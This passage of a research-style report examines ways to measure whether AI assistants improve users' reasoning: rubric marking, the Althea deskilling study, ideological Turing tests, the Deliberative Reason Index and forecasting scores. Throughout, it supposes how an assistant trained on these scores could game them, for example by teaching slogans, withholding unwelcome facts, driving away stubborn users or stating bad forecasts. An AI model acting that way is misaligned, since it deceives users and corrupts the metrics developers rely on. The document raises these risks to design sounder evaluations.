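The AI group gained 3.40 points more than the teacher-led group, but inquiry without AI accounts for 2.04 of those points. The AI's added advantage was largest on monitoring, planning and considering the people affected. Within the AI group, students who checked its claims against the sources more often also gained more (a correlation of 0.52), though diligent students might both check more and learn more.

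The results show that markers can apply such a rubric consistently. When a second marker rescored some of the worksheets, agreement ranged from substantial to near-perfect. The results are weaker evidence that the assistant improved students' reasoning. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so differences between classes or teachers could explain part of the gap. Gousopoulos also reported no delayed test. The inquiry lessons also followed the seven steps, so those students had practised what the markers were looking for. They could have learned that a good answer includes a monitoring plan without getting better at making decisions.

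None of the 1,890 step scores fell, which is also odd. Even with careful marking, a few students would normally do worse the second time because they were tired or had interpreted the task differently. Perhaps the markers could tell which worksheets came later and expected improvement. A developer using this kind of rubric should hide from the markers the order of the answers and whether the user had an assistant.

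### What users can do once the help is gone

Users who can explain their reasoning well straight after a conversation may not be able to do so later. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could judge disputed claims with an AI fact-checking system, also called Althea, and again ten days later without it. The study enrolled 961 US adults. One group read Althea's suggested verdict with supporting sources. A second group used Althea to explore the evidence, for example by choosing whether to look at a source's record or the arguments on each side, and updated their judgement as they went. A third group checked claims with whatever websites or tools they normally used, and a fourth read unrelated news.

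| Group | Correct at first | Correct on new claims after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict from Althea | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea made people much more accurate at judging claims while they used it. Ten days later, its users were no better at judging new claims than people who had only read the news. Churina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy with help and the skill people keep afterwards. A developer who tested users right after the conversation on the claims they had just discussed would have chosen Althea over independent search.

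The comparison between Althea and the news is fairly strong, because the researchers assigned people to those three groups at random. The result for independent search is less certain, because the researchers recruited that group later and only 45.8% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the others. Dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the missing people would have had to score about 48% to bring the group's average down to that of the news readers. But these participants had already practised working without Althea, and some may also have searched the web again during the second survey.

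In earlier interviews with eight people, one said of Althea, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." The survey results are a reason to be cautious about such feelings. The survey compared people's verdicts with fact-checkers' labels but didn't score their explanations, so it can't show whether people who explained their verdicts well would have kept the skill. It does show why a changed case should be new to the user, and why at least some users should get it days later.

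*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also used an answer key, and tested people on a simple kind of changed case. Its 704 UK participants practised ten fraction problems, then tried six alone that used the same operations with new numbers, so remembering an answer didn't help. The assistant gave a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. People with this assistant got 62% of the final problems right and people without one got 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people with an assistant, each additional practice problem on which they asked for the full answer went with 32% lower odds of solving each final problem. This may be because weaker students ask for more answers, though the calculation adjusted for their confidence.

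Some participants also got feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about 50%, although the 95% interval for the second effect runs from 2% lower odds to 133% higher. The results for fractions suggest that what users do during a conversation affects whether they can handle a new case, but they don't show that the same holds for a decision about rent control.

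### Parrots, good writers and silent experts

A changed case reveals when a tenant is only repeating the assistant's words, but only if the assistant hasn't prepared her for it. An assistant trained on these scores could end each conversation with likely changes and model answers. If the grader writes the case after the conversation, based on the user's own explanation, the assistant has to prepare her for many possibilities. With enough of them, the assistant has to teach her, because the easiest way to handle twenty possible changes to a rent law is to understand how the law works. The assistant could still make the follow-up questions predictable by giving every user the same simple argument.

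Marking explanations also favours people who write well. Gousopoulos acknowledges that worksheets may favour fluent students. Subtracting a baseline score helps, because if fluency adds two marks both before and after the conversation, the gain is unaffected. But users can also pick up polished phrases from the assistant, and the gain then includes their improved wording. Users could speak instead of writing, and a program could reduce each answer to a list of claims and the links between them before the grader sees it. The program's output would need checking, because a language model summarising a muddled answer may add a link that the user never made.

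Changed cases favour educated people in another way, because schools give pupils a lot of practice with imaginary situations. Someone who has never had to argue about an invented law may reject the premise and say the council would never pass such a law. A concrete version may work better, such as a letter telling the tenant that her landlord can't sell while she lives there. Developers should also compare gains across levels of education. Otherwise an assistant could earn most of its reward by helping people who already find explaining easy.

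Some people judge well but can't say how. An experienced nurse choosing between jobs might visit a clinic and sense that she would be unhappy there. She may have noticed how the staff speak to each other, but all she can say is that it felt wrong. Her explanation would score close to zero, and an assistant trained on such scores would steer people towards choices that are easy to defend, such as the job with better pay.

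The grader can ask a user about choices instead of reasons, such as whether she would take a job in a different building, with different hours, or with a different team. If only a different team changes her answer, she has shown what she was responding to without having to explain it. This works only if the grader thinks to ask about the team. Consistent answers also don't prove that her reason is good, since prejudice can be consistent too. But asking about choices is fairer than treating silence as ignorance, because a silent user may lack a reason or may have one she can't put into words. In Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment, self-rated understanding fell after the request for reasons mainly among people who could give no reason for their position.

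The procedure is also a lot to ask of someone who came for help. Three tasks might take five or ten minutes, longer than many conversations with an assistant. In the Althea study, participants gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 to the session in which the search group judged five new claims without any tool. Every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. Points may not make the tasks more appealing. Maier and colleagues gave some participants fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for more help. These participants used it less, but they did no better on the final test and reported more mental effort than those who got feedback.

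A developer needs explanations from only a sample of users. If the developer invited one user in a hundred and a third of those invited agreed, about 940,000 conversations would supply the 1,570 users per version needed to detect a small effect. A large company could easily reach that number. However, people who agree to explain their reasoning are probably better at it than those who decline. Paying participants would bring in some people who would otherwise decline.

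Users who will have to defend their conclusions to others may benefit from explaining their reasoning, so the assistant can offer them a follow-up question as practice.

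## Testing whether users can state the other side of a contested question

A tenant who can defend her vote against rent control may still not understand why her neighbour is voting for it. A grader can test this by asking her to make the case for rent control, then asking its supporters whether she has stated it well.

Testing whether people can state the other side's view is called an ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a 2011 Econlib post. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said that liberals could state the conservative view but conservatives couldn't state the liberal one. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

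Nobody has to decide which side is right. A liberal reader who is wrong about economics still knows what liberals believe, so the answer key is simply what the holders of a view accept as their own. In the tenant's case, supporters of rent control would mark her statement of the case for it, and the grader would need no opinion on what a cap does to the supply of homes. (Someone still has to decide which questions count as contested.)

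The legal scholar Ilya Somin reported on an early attempt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). Most readers found his imitation of a liberal unconvincing. He pointed out that they already knew he was a libertarian and that he hadn't used much aggressive rhetoric. If the lack of such rhetoric made him less convincing, readers were partly judging his tone rather than his grasp of the arguments.

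### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a ten-minute task. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Participants imagined chatting with someone from each side and, for each chat, wrote three reasons the other person might give.

Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with 60 reasons each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each reason got ratings from ten people on each side, who did not know who had written it. Before the ratings, the researchers put every reason into the first person and removed insults. For example, a remark about "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic became "I think I will become magnetic". This editing probably made some imitations easier to accept.

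An imitation could pass by either of two criteria. The absolute criterion required a rating of 6 or 7 from someone who held the view. The relative criterion required a rating at least as high as the average that holders of the view gave to reasons from their own side, rounded to a whole number.

| Case being made | Holders' own reasons | Opponents' imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
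|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For vaccination | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccination | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

The second row shows why the criteria can disagree. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from other non-vegans, so vegans needed only a 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to pass the relative test. The average ratings are easier to compare. Imitations scored lower than genuine reasons in all six cases, but by an average of only 0.34 points.

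Brand and colleagues also found that people who passed thought better of their opponents, though how much better depended on the criterion. Under the absolute criterion, 70% of those who passed on veganism rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. The absolute test was much easier for non-vegans, who may already have had kinder views of the other side, which could explain most of the larger difference. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

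People who said they often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. Self-reports of reading are imprecise, but the result raises doubts about whether a useful conversation with an assistant would improve the score.

American party politics leaves even less room for improvement. For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 people wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". Half were pretending to belong to the other party, and they earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people judged 16 statements each and earned up to $4 for accuracy. They did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

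A statistical model could tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the two did differ. But a developer shouldn't simply replace the human readers with such a model. The model may be detecting habits of wording, and an assistant trained on its classifications would then teach users those habits.

### A reward from opponents' ratings

Suppose the tenant opposes the cap. After the conversation, she writes three reasons a supporter might give. Ten supporters rate them, mixed in with reasons that other supporters wrote for themselves. Her score is

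S = min(0, R_user − R_holders)

where R_user is the average rating of her reasons and R_holders is the average rating of the supporters' own. The score can't rise above zero, so the assistant gains nothing by helping her sound more appealing to supporters than they sound to each other. The reward is her score minus that of a comparable tenant who had no assistant.

With invented ratings, the calculation might look like this:

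| Tenant without the assistant | Rating | Tenant with the assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want a cheap flat." | 3.1 | "A sudden increase can force a family to leave its school and friends." | 6.0 |
| "Landlords are greedy." | 4.3 | "Moving is expensive, so landlords can overcharge people who are settled." | 5.1 |
| "Rents are too high." | 5.5 | "My rent has gone up faster than my pay." | 5.7 |
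| Average | 4.3 | Average | 5.6 |

If the supporters' own reasons average 5.8, the scores are −1.5 and −0.2, and the reward is the difference, 1.3. A user who hasn't taken a side could state each side's case to a separate panel. Counting only the lower score would stop the assistant from neglecting either side.

A reward this large is possible only because the tenant without the assistant did badly. Most users have little left to gain, which is a bigger problem than the cost of collecting ratings. In the data from Brand and colleagues, ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so closing the whole average gap of 0.34 would be an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for advice outcomes, detecting that effect would take about 440 ratings for each version of the assistant, and detecting one a quarter the size would take about 7,000. The true numbers would be higher,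 because ratings of the same person's reasons tend to be similar. The cost is still manageable, since the researchers paid £1.75 for 60 ratings, or about 3p each.

The test may be more useful on less familiar subjects. Experimental History suggests that people passed because they hear about the two parties constantly, and mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. People might also do poorly on a local rent cap. Developers could first try the test without an assistant, and use it only on subjects where people clearly struggle to state the other side.

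### Passing without understanding

An assistant could raise the tenant's score by giving her three popular slogans to copy. Brand and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for good or logical reasons, and they note that a group's members are most likely to accept the reasons the group offers most often. In the invented example, the point about the cost of moving explains the most about why supporters want a cap, yet it gets the lowest of the assisted tenant's ratings. An assistant trained on these scores would replace it with something like "Everyone deserves a home".

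Caplan's version is harder to pass this way because the judges can ask questions. While the tenant is still playing her part, a supporter could ask her whether the cap should apply to newly built flats. If she knows only the slogans, she'll have to guess. But live questioning takes everyone far more time than rating a list, and panel members may not know what to ask.

Someone can parrot an argument without understanding why anyone holds it, as one of Caplan's readers objected in a comment on Econlib. Brand and colleagues similarly describe accurate mimicry as necessary but not sufficient for productive disagreement. To test for understanding, a grader could then ask the tenant which of the supporters' claims she would have to accept before changing her vote. If she names one that supporters don't rely on, she can repeat their argument but doesn't understand it.

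The panel may also prefer a flattering account to an accurate one. Müller's research found that both fairness and people's own finances help explain support for rent control. Supporters might still agree more readily with "I want my neighbours to be able to stay" than with "I want my own rent to stay low". The ceiling on the score removes the reward for outdoing real supporters, but an assistant could still reach it by teaching only the flattering reasons. Asking the panel how often people on their side give each reason would help, as would comparing the user's list with reasons that supporters wrote privately. Neither would reveal motives that supporters don't admit even to themselves.

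### Do people's reasons match their choices?

Political scientists have developed another measure that needs no right answer, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). It compares how much people agree about the considerations in a dispute with how much they agree about what to do. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) use it to study citizens' juries and similar forums.

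One jury discussed a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Before and after their discussions, its 12 members sorted statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree" by how much they agreed with them. They also ranked five options, from surfacing the road to closing it. For every pair of members, the researchers calculated one correlation between their views on the statements and another between their rankings. The index is high when the two correlations are close. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

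DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs)

where ρ_C is a pair's correlation on considerations and ρ_P is its correlation on preferences. A score of 1 means that the two match for every pair, and random answers give a score near 0.

Suppose three voters, Ana, Ben and Cal, discuss rent control. Ana and Ben have similar concerns, but at first they rank the options very differently. After talking, they have the same concerns as before, but their rankings have changed.

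| Pair | Considerations | Preferences before | Gap before | Preferences after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cal | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cal | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 0.60 to 0.17, so the index rises from −0.20 to 0.67. Ana and Cal disagree about the options more than they did at the start, but their disagreement now reflects their different concerns.

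The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed. It rose most in the rainforest jury, from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in a group that was briefed on how to deliberate, and from 0.43 to 0.67 in one that also worked out its own rules and did mindfulness exercises. It fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in a control group that only answered the surveys. Across all the forums, group-building activities before the discussion were the strongest predictor of improvement.

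A developer could adapt the index for an assistant's users by pairing each user with the members of a fixed reference group. However, the standard would then be how that group connects concerns to choices. For example, an elderly landlord who lives on the rent from a single flat may share most of the group's concerns but have one that outweighs all the rest. He would sensibly rank the options differently from people who otherwise resemble him, which would lower his score.

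The formula can also reward rote learning. If two camps memorised exactly opposite lists of considerations and exactly opposite rankings, both correlations would be 1 for pairs within a camp and −1 for pairs across camps. The group would get a perfect score even if nobody could explain how any consideration led to a choice.

The index can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. Niemeyer and colleagues report that in a forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left when they realised their views wouldn't prevail, and the score then improved. An assistant that drove stubborn users away before the final survey could benefit in the same way.

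The results also depend on which statements the survey includes, so scores from different surveys aren't strictly comparable. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, criticises the usual method for relying on a few interviews and limited media analysis, and for lacking common standards. Flechtner instead proposes having a language model draft the statements from a large collection of news articles. This saves labour and can cover more of the public debate, but if the same model were also the assistant, it would help write the test used to score it.

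Language models may be poor substitutes for a panel of people who really hold different views. In the 2026 study, Flechtner examined 1,320 discussions between groups of five AI agents, along with 660 runs in which the agents only answered the surveys. When the instructions spelled out good deliberation, the index rose by about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 in human assemblies. The agents were nearly as respectful and thorough as people, but their starting views were only about a third as diverse. Personas based on real survey answers made them more diverse than people, but their scores still didn't improve.

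### Hearing opposing arguments or making them

An assistant can present the other side itself or get the user to argue for it. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches with 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Some participants defended their own view on a topic such as postal voting while a GPT-5.1 chatbot argued against them. Others argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays for one side or the other without a chatbot. Two weeks later, 350 participants returned for a second session on a new topic.

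Hearing the other side had a larger immediate effect than constructing its arguments. It narrowed the gap between people's opinions of their own side and of their opponents by 0.21 standard deviations more, and moved their positions 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side. People who constructed the arguments reported less empathy with the other side's perspective than people who wrote such arguments alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent defence of their real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it.

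By the start of the second session, hostility had rebounded among people who had heard opposing arguments, although the question now concerned opponents on a different topic. Among people who had constructed arguments, self-reported perspective-taking rose slightly between the sessions (0.17 standard deviations). This is only weak evidence that constructing arguments has a delayed benefit, because the analysis was exploratory and the essay comparison had only ten people. Hostility among people who constructed arguments also fell by 0.26 standard deviations more when the chatbot was friendlier and discussed the issue instead of trying to win a debate.

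Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used the ideological Turing test to reduce hostility. In their study, 203 students either wrote about a divisive issue or debated it with another student in an anonymous chat, some defending their own view and others the opposite one. Judges chose the better argument and guessed who was pretending, and students earned a bonus for winning on both counts.

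| Students arguing the opposite view | Warmth towards opponents, immediately | Warmth after 2–6 weeks | Change of position, immediately | Change of position after 2–6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.45 | −0.15 (not significant) | +0.91 | +0.73 |
| Debating | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.61 | +0.50 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Debating seems to have had a more lasting effect on warmth than writing did, but only 52 students were in the writing sessions, and the researchers ran those after all the debates instead of randomly assigning students to a format. Students who argued for the view opposite their own didn't warm to their opponents reliably more than those who argued for their own view.

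Stating the other side's case can move people towards it, so a developer who tested the tenant before and after a conversation might mistake the effect of the first test for the effect of the assistant. The developer could avoid this by testing each user only once and comparing those who used the assistant with those who didn't.

Students whom the judges rated as more authentic or better at arguing didn't warm to their opponents more than other students did. The estimates are imprecise, but they don't support the idea that stating the other side well is what reduces hostility. The party experiment doesn't support it either. Democrats and Republicans could imitate each other convincingly, yet according to Experimental History, 83% of Democrats have an unfavourable view of Republicans, and Republicans feel much the same about them.

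A chatbot can also reduce hostility without improving understanding, for example by persuading people or just making the other side seem pleasant. Zhu and colleagues estimated that changes of position could account for only 15% of the extra reduction in hostility from hearing opposing arguments. The rest might come from correcting stereotypes, which would be a form of understanding, or merely from the chatbot's manner. Their study can't separate these two explanations because it didn't test whether participants could state the other side's case afterwards.

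Changes of opinion can also result from persuasion alone. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot before discussing a social issue with another person. Those whose chatbot consistently opposed them changed their opinions more than those whose chatbot agreed with them or stayed balanced. They also trusted their chatbot less, so a reward based on immediate ratings would probably discourage an assistant from challenging its users.

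Understanding an opponent better can increase hostility. The tenant may assume that supporters want a temporary cap, then learn that many want a permanent one and would accept fewer new homes in return. She can now state their case more accurately, but she likes them less. An assistant rewarded for reducing hostility would earn more by not telling her what those supporters want.

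## Research help: questions answered later or never

Nobody yet knows why swift numbers halved in one town but not in the next, and there is no opposing camp to judge the ecology student's explanation. She can still show understanding by predicting what the next count will find, spotting a flaw in an analysis, redoing the analysis when an assumption changes, and saying what remains unknown. Predictions have the advantage that they can eventually be checked against what happens.

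### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the student suspects that roof repairs have sealed the holes where swifts nest. Before talking to the assistant, and again afterwards, she gives probabilities for several things that next summer's count will settle. The grader marks each one with the Brier score, the squared distance between her probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

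B = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people can expect to do best by stating what they really believe. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so if the grader uses 1 − B as the score, honest probabilities maximise it. Using the plain distance between p and o would not work, because someone who believes 70% would lose 0.42 on average by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

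With invented numbers, the student's forecasts might look like this:

| Event next summer | Before | After | Happened? | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's count falls again | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Streets with repaired roofs lose more nests than others | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Swifts use the new nest boxes | 0.70 | 0.30 | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
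| The next town's count stays within 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | No | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | | 0.315 | 0.215 |

Her average improves by 0.10. The assistant's reward is this improvement minus the improvement of a comparable student who spent the same time reading without the assistant. If the developer pays her, the payment should depend on each forecast separately, because paying for improvement would encourage her to make her first forecasts bad on purpose.

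Four forecasts provide little evidence about the assistant. Suppose an event's true probability is 70% and the conversation moves her forecast from 50% to 70%. Her Brier score will be 0.16 better if the event happens but 0.24 worse if it doesn't, so this useful correction will count against the assistant 30% of the time. The average benefit is 0.04. With the same statistical thresholds as for advice outcomes, a developer would need about 165 independent forecasts like this to detect it.

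### Forecasting with an assistant

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 six questions that would resolve by the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. The answers were quantities, so the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true value instead of using Brier scores. One group consulted GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

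Compared with the control group, errors were 24% lower with the careful assistant and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be chance. It reversed when the researchers left out one question that had an unusually large effect on the results, with errors 41% lower with the careful assistant and 29% lower with the biased one. The experiment is good evidence that a capable assistant helped people forecast, but weaker evidence that the quality of its advice mattered.

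In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) studied how people used such help. Participants worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts on live questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet money on events. Ming then grouped the participants who had an AI model by how they had worked with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

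| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| No model | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Models alone (average of four) | n/a | 5.5 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Market price | n/a | 3.5 |

People who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, while those who reasoned with it nearly matched the market. But the groups were tiny, and the people who reasoned with the model were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, so the study can't show that reasoning with the model made them accurate.

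Another 30 people used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Those who would probably have copied its answers if it had given any scored 14.9, about the same as people with no model. This suggests that the copiers in the main study gained little beyond the answer itself, although the withholding model was also weak. Users rated their satisfaction with it at about 1 to 2 out of 10, so training on immediate ratings would quickly remove this behaviour.

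Assistants may also help most where people already know something. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), AI agents joined groups forecasting sports results. The groups beat the accuracy expected from betting odds when picking winners, but fell short of it on over/under bets, with or without the agents. The researchers suspect that the agents can't help much when people are largely guessing. In more than 80% of survey responses, participants said the agents had helped.

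### Forecasting after the assistant has gone

Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Ming reported a later round in which the same people forecast alone. The closest evidence comes from medical images, where the answers are already known. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be cancerous. They practised on 100 images with the right answers shown, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own judgements, and finally judged 120 new images alone.

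The AI was right 94% of the time, and the researchers showed its predictions to three groups in different ways. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy and so were often close to 0 or 100%, and the third saw only labels. Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration, which is how closely their probabilities match how often they are right.

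Splitting the Brier score into parts shows what they learned. Half the cells were cancerous, so

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + 0.25

where resolution measures how well someone's probabilities separate cancerous cells from healthy ones. In the cautious group, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 and resolution rose from 0.058 to about 0.068. The average Brier score therefore improved from about 0.255, slightly worse than always saying 50%, to about 0.223. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from people becoming less extreme, and the small rise in resolution didn't differ reliably from the other groups'.

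Knowing how far to trust one's own judgement is a useful skill, but it isn't knowledge of cells or swifts. An assistant could earn a reward by telling every overconfident user to move their forecasts towards 50%. It might also learn to understate its confidence, since the display that described the AI most accurately taught people nothing about calibration. The developer could reward resolution separately, although measuring it takes many forecasts.

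*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) also found a lasting benefit in cancer diagnosis. Novices who had trained with AI were later better calibrated when working alone than those who had trained without it (the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.102, against 0.136). So practising with an AI can improve unaided judgement on a repeated task with quick feedback. Whether it makes people better at forecasting events is still unknown. It may not, since the Othello players lost their lead once they no longer had the assistant.

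### Copying the assistant's forecast

The student could also improve her score by asking the assistant for its probabilities and copying them. This would often work well, since several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

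Forecasters can score well on the benchmark by copying market prices. For questions taken from prediction markets, they can see a recent price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.9 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than that. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they too would have scored higher by copying it.

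If people give the correct answer a higher probability after a conversation, that gain alone isn't enough to show that they understand more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that this probability rose from 0.52 to 0.75 after people talked to a language model. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. People could have improved this much just by adopting the model's answers, and they would have been slightly more accurate if they had always done so.

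Dominus recommends measuring forecasters against the score for copying. This works for a benchmark, but it would backfire as a reward for an assistant. If the student had to beat the assistant's own forecast, the assistant could make that easier by stating a bad one. It would be safer to ask her to forecast events that never came up in the conversation, after she has lost access to the assistant. For example, if they discussed nest boxes, she could forecast what will happen on a street where builders have left the old holes open.

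### The questions that resolve

Research questions can resolve sooner if someone already has the answer. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and trained software agents trade contracts on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The results weren't public yet, so participants couldn't look them up. A grader could likewise withhold swift counts from a third town and ask the student to predict them.

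Most questions in a thesis have no such shortcut, and those that resolve soon may not be the ones that matter. Good Judgment, which sells forecasting services, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Dominus found that about half of its market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

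The student wants to know why the swifts disappeared, but she can't learn that from next summer's count, because she could predict another fall without an explanation, just by extending the trend. A better question is one for which rival explanations predict different answers. If sealed holes caused the decline, repaired streets should lose more nests than others, but if the insects that swifts eat have become scarce across the town, the losses should be more even. Even then, the result may fit a third explanation that nobody has considered, such as noise from the building work.

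Part of understanding a subject is knowing which results can't be predicted yet. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences about 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Language models had a similar overall accuracy (14–26%), but their accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they judged an outcome to be. Newer models may do better. The student could mark the predictions she would rely on without waiting for the count, and the grader could later check whether she was right about those more often than about the others.

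### Planted flaws and changed assumptions

A grader who doesn't want to wait until next summer can give the student a short analysis with a mistake in it. The analysis might compare a June count in one year with a late-August count in another, when most swifts have already left for Africa. She has to find the mistake, say how it affects the conclusion, and suggest a repair. The grader planted the mistake, so this probe has an answer key even though the research question has none.

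Some of the analyses should be sound, or she could pass by objecting to everything. A simple score is

S = share of flawed analyses she rejects − share of sound ones she rejects

A user who rejects every analysis scores 1 − 1 = 0. If she rejects eight of ten flawed analyses and two of ten sound ones, she scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The grader also needs to read her reasons, because she may find a real mistake that the grader overlooked.

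The other quick probe changes an assumption. Suppose observers counted 200 swifts in the first year and 100 in the last, and her analysis assumes that they noticed the same share of the birds in both years. The grader tells her that they noticed 80% in the first year but only 50% in the last. She should work out that there were about 200 / 0.8 = 250 birds in the first year and 100 / 0.5 = 200 in the last, a fall of 20% instead of 50%. She should also see that much of the decline she was trying to explain may never have happened.

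These probes resemble the changed case for rent control, except that more of the marking rests on arithmetic or a known error. They lack the experimental record that forecasting has. The grader can plant only mistakes that someone already knows how to recognise, whereas an open question may depend on a mistake that the whole field has missed. An assistant could also teach the student a checklist of common errors. She could then pass both probes with a false explanation of the decline, because neither probe checks it against new evidence.

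### Testing whether authors understand their proofs

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test understanding because AI lets people produce work they don't grasp. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. A computer had checked some of them line by line, so those results, unlike the ecology student's answer, are known to be correct. But a correct proof doesn't show what its human authors understand.

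STOC, a leading conference in the field, had already announced new rules for 2027 in response to the rise of generative AI. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee writes that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. It fears talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains it. The committee also limited authors to five submissions each, but the public list still shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

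STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20-to-30-minute video on the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers judge mainly the paper and don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A recorded talk is a weak test of an author's understanding, because the author can rehearse an explanation that an assistant wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects AI-written scripts to be easy to spot, but he worries that judging papers by their videos could hurt non-native English speakers and make unconscious bias worse.

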